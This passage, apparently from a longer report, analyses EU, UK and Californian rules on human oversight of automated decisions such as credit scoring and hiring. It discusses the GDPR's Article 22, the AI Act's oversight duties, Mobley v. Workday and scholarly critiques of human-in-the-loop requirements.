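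A company can still claim that part of the explanation is a trade secret. As MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) explains, it must then give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. SCHUFA had decided for itself that its secrets outweighed OQ's request.

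This right to an explanation applies to automated decisions. A bank that has an employee properly examine each application may therefore owe its customers less explanation under the GDPR than a bank that lets a program decide, even though the employee could explain a refusal more easily.

### Proposals to change Article 22

Article 22 had not changed by November 2026, but an amendment was under discussion. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One change concerns Article 22's exception for decisions necessary for a contract. A customer can argue that automating a decision isn't necessary if a person could make it, and the Commission wanted to rule out this argument.

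An early text from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate the proposal, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). However, the Council's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), includes an explanatory paragraph that would let a company automate a decision even though "the decision could also be taken by a human".

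In an interview in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026), EDRi's Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal objects that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. The risk is real, since companies design their own business models. But under a strict reading the exception would almost never apply, because a lender can nearly always hire more people to make the decisions. The safeguards matter more than the exception's wording, because customers lose less from automation if they can get a competent person to reconsider a refusal.

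The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will begin only once its members have agreed on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a study in which the European Trade Union Institute expects the package to weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

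### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 mainly protects people from decisions made without a human. The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems like those in the earlier cases, such as software that scores borrowers, screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a place at a university. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, is also high-risk.

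Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. The Act lists what the log must contain for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, including who verified each result, but it has no such list for credit scoring or recruitment. A bank's log could therefore meet the general requirement without showing whether an employee read the file, or what they thought before they saw the score.

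Under Article 14, the company that develops the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since the medical students in the prescribing experiment made many automation bias errors despite a warning.

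Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which would have helped the advisers in Polish job centres whose managers discouraged overrides. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months, but a legal dispute can last much longer. OQ complained to the commissioner in 2018 and was still waiting for an answer from the CJEU five years later. A lender that kept its logs for only the minimum time might no longer have them when a case like this reached court.

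The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions, a limit that Article 86 of the AI Act partly makes up for. If a decision significantly affects a person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if a human was involved. A customer whose bank really did have an employee examine the application could therefore still ask how much the score had counted.

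The high-risk duties, including those on logs and oversight, were originally due to apply in August 2026, but companies now have more time to prepare. *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. It describes a provisional agreement from May 2026, but Clubic's *la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les règles* confirms that this part of the package is now in force and gives the same months for both deadlines.

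### "Meaningful" involvement in Britain and California

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A bank employee who follows a credit score without reading the applicant's file would probably not be meaningfully involved.

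British organisations may make most significant decisions automatically as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. If a lender's human reviewer turns out to be nominal, the lender has therefore usually failed to provide safeguards under British law, whereas in the EU it may have had no right to automate the decision.

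A California law from September 2026 prohibits employers from using AI alone to dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated management, the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025. How well the new law protects workers will depend on how much a manager must do for a dismissal not to count as made by AI alone. If a signature were enough, an employer could comply by having a manager sign each dismissal.

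California's privacy regulator has a more demanding definition of human involvement in separate rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is more useful than the word "meaningful" because an investigator can check each part. For instance, a reviewer who sees only the score cannot analyse anything else. But the definition does not say how long the analysis should take, so an employee with full authority and thirty seconds per case might still formally satisfy it.

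### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in a federal court in California in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software, that every employer rejected him, and that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies discriminating and says that employers make the hiring decisions.

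American employment discrimination law applies to employers and their agents, so the dispute is partly about whether Workday can be an agent. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim that it was one to proceed because, if Mobley's account is true, employers had delegated to Workday the traditional hiring tasks of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. She dismissed his alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

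Neither ruling found that Workday's software had discriminated, or that it had rejected Mobley without a person's involvement. At the first stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the conduct described would break the law. The second ruling allowed similar claims to go forward together, but Mobley would still have to prove what the software did.

Workday's defence, like SCHUFA's, is that its customers decide. The CJEU tested this by asking how strongly the lender relied on the score, while Judge Lin asked what task the employers had allegedly handed over to Workday. Under either approach, the case against Workday would be weaker if a recruiter read every application and used Workday's recommendation as one opinion among several. If the software rejects people before any recruiter sees them, as the program at St George's did, it is hard to say that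 the recruiter decided.

### Three arrangements under the same rules

The table shows how the European rules would probably apply to three ways of deciding on a loan. Courts have not confirmed all of these results.

| Arrangement | GDPR, Article 22 | UK rule | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee approves the program's output unread | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards | The lender probably fails its duty to provide capable overseers |
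| An employee examines the case and can overrule the program | The loan decision is outside the article, but a supplier's score may still fall under it | Outside the rule | The lender can meet the duty, and the customer can ask what role the AI played |
| A program trained on past staff decisions decides alone | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards | The lender still has to assign people to oversee the program |

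Courts have already examined whether human review was more than nominal. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard claims from drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the deactivations, but the court concluded from the evidence that their involvement was little more than symbolic. A company that wants to rely on human review therefore has to be able to prove what its reviewers did.

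Like Allegheny County's screeners, a reviewer needs facts that the program lacks as well as the authority to disagree with it. A bank employee who has only SCHUFA's score has little use for that authority, because the employee has no basis for a different decision.

Under Article 22, a program that imitates 20 experienced employees still processes an application automatically, because none of those employees saw it. A lender might argue that people did decide, since the program reproduces the employees' judgement, but they are no more involved in the decision than the people whose repayments were used to train SCHUFA's formula.

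If the lender relies on the contract exception or on consent, the customer can demand that a person intervene. A lender whose system imitates its employees must then consult a person, as it would with a consulting system. It therefore has to keep employees who can assess a loan, even if the program copies them perfectly.

The duty to explain is also difficult to meet with a system that imitates people. A lender that tells a customer "Our staff would have refused you" explains very little about the procedure and principles that the program actually applied. It is more useful to explain how different data would have changed the decision. At St George's, some applicants would have learned that they would have got an interview with a European surname, and no school could have sent out that explanation without noticing the problem. But few lenders would volunteer the most embarrassing comparison,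 and a customer who doesn't know what data the program uses may not know which comparison to request.

In consulting systems, these rules apply separately to each decision. The insurer in the earlier example let its program decide 900 of 1,000 claims and sent the other 100 to a clerk, who accepted half of the program's suggestions without reading them. The insurer could truthfully say that it refers doubtful cases to a person, but a court might find that software alone had decided 950 claims.

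### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies requiring human oversight. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some require that staff be able to override the algorithm, and some require meaningful human involvement. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and can rarely tell which is which.

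His second argument, which builds on the first, is that an oversight rule can make a system acceptable that an agency might otherwise have had to abandon. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use a risk score that critics consider unreliable. The agency promises that an employee will always make the final decision, which answers the critics well enough for the agency to go ahead. If the employee then fails to catch the score's errors, they still affect the public, and the agency can blame the employee. Elish described the same transfer of blame to supervising drivers.

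Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for a given decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and approve or reject it. He calls this institutional oversight, as opposed to oversight by individual employees.

The evidence supports only part of Green's first argument, because some overseers, such as Allegheny's screeners, do catch errors. His demand for evidence about each system is therefore more convincing than a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. His study reviews policies and earlier research, so it does not measure how often the 41 policies failed in practice.

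### Regulating the person and the machine together

Like Green, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, dislike adding a person as an afterthought, but they draw a different conclusion. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists engineers use to divide work between what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they assume that adding a person to a program will combine the strengths of both. The combination may instead have new faults, such as a handover that comes too late for the person to act.

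Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the whole system, beginning with why the person is there. They list nine possible roles, and a person who suits one may be useless in another. A bank employee who is supposed to correct errors needs the applicant's documents and time to read them. If the purpose is to treat the applicant with dignity, the employee needs to listen to them, even if the decision stays the same. Almost any employee can fill the role if the purpose is only to slow the process down. The list also includes absorbing blame, a role that organisations seldom assign explicitly.

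Once regulators know the purpose, they can set requirements for the screens, training, workload and handovers it depends on. Crootof and colleagues take examples from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators already do some of this. Such requirements address Green's worry about blame well, because an employer that allowed only thirty seconds per file would itself be breaking a rule, whatever its employee clicked. They address his worry about legitimacy less well, because a well-designed screen can still help an employee apply a score that the agency should never have adopted.

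The two proposals are compatible. Green's is limited, though, because an elected council can vote on a welfare agency's algorithm but not on a bank's. For private companies, rules about the whole system may be more practical, as long as they also require the evidence he demands.

The AI Act places duties on both the developer and the deployer, and covers design as well as staffing, but it does not specifically require a deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch. A bank could measure this by adding 50 old applications with deliberately wrong scores to its employees' queue and stopping those decisions before they reached a customer. If the employees corrected 40 of the 50, the bank would have good evidence that they do more than follow the score. If they corrected only five, it would learn that its loan decisions are largely automated.
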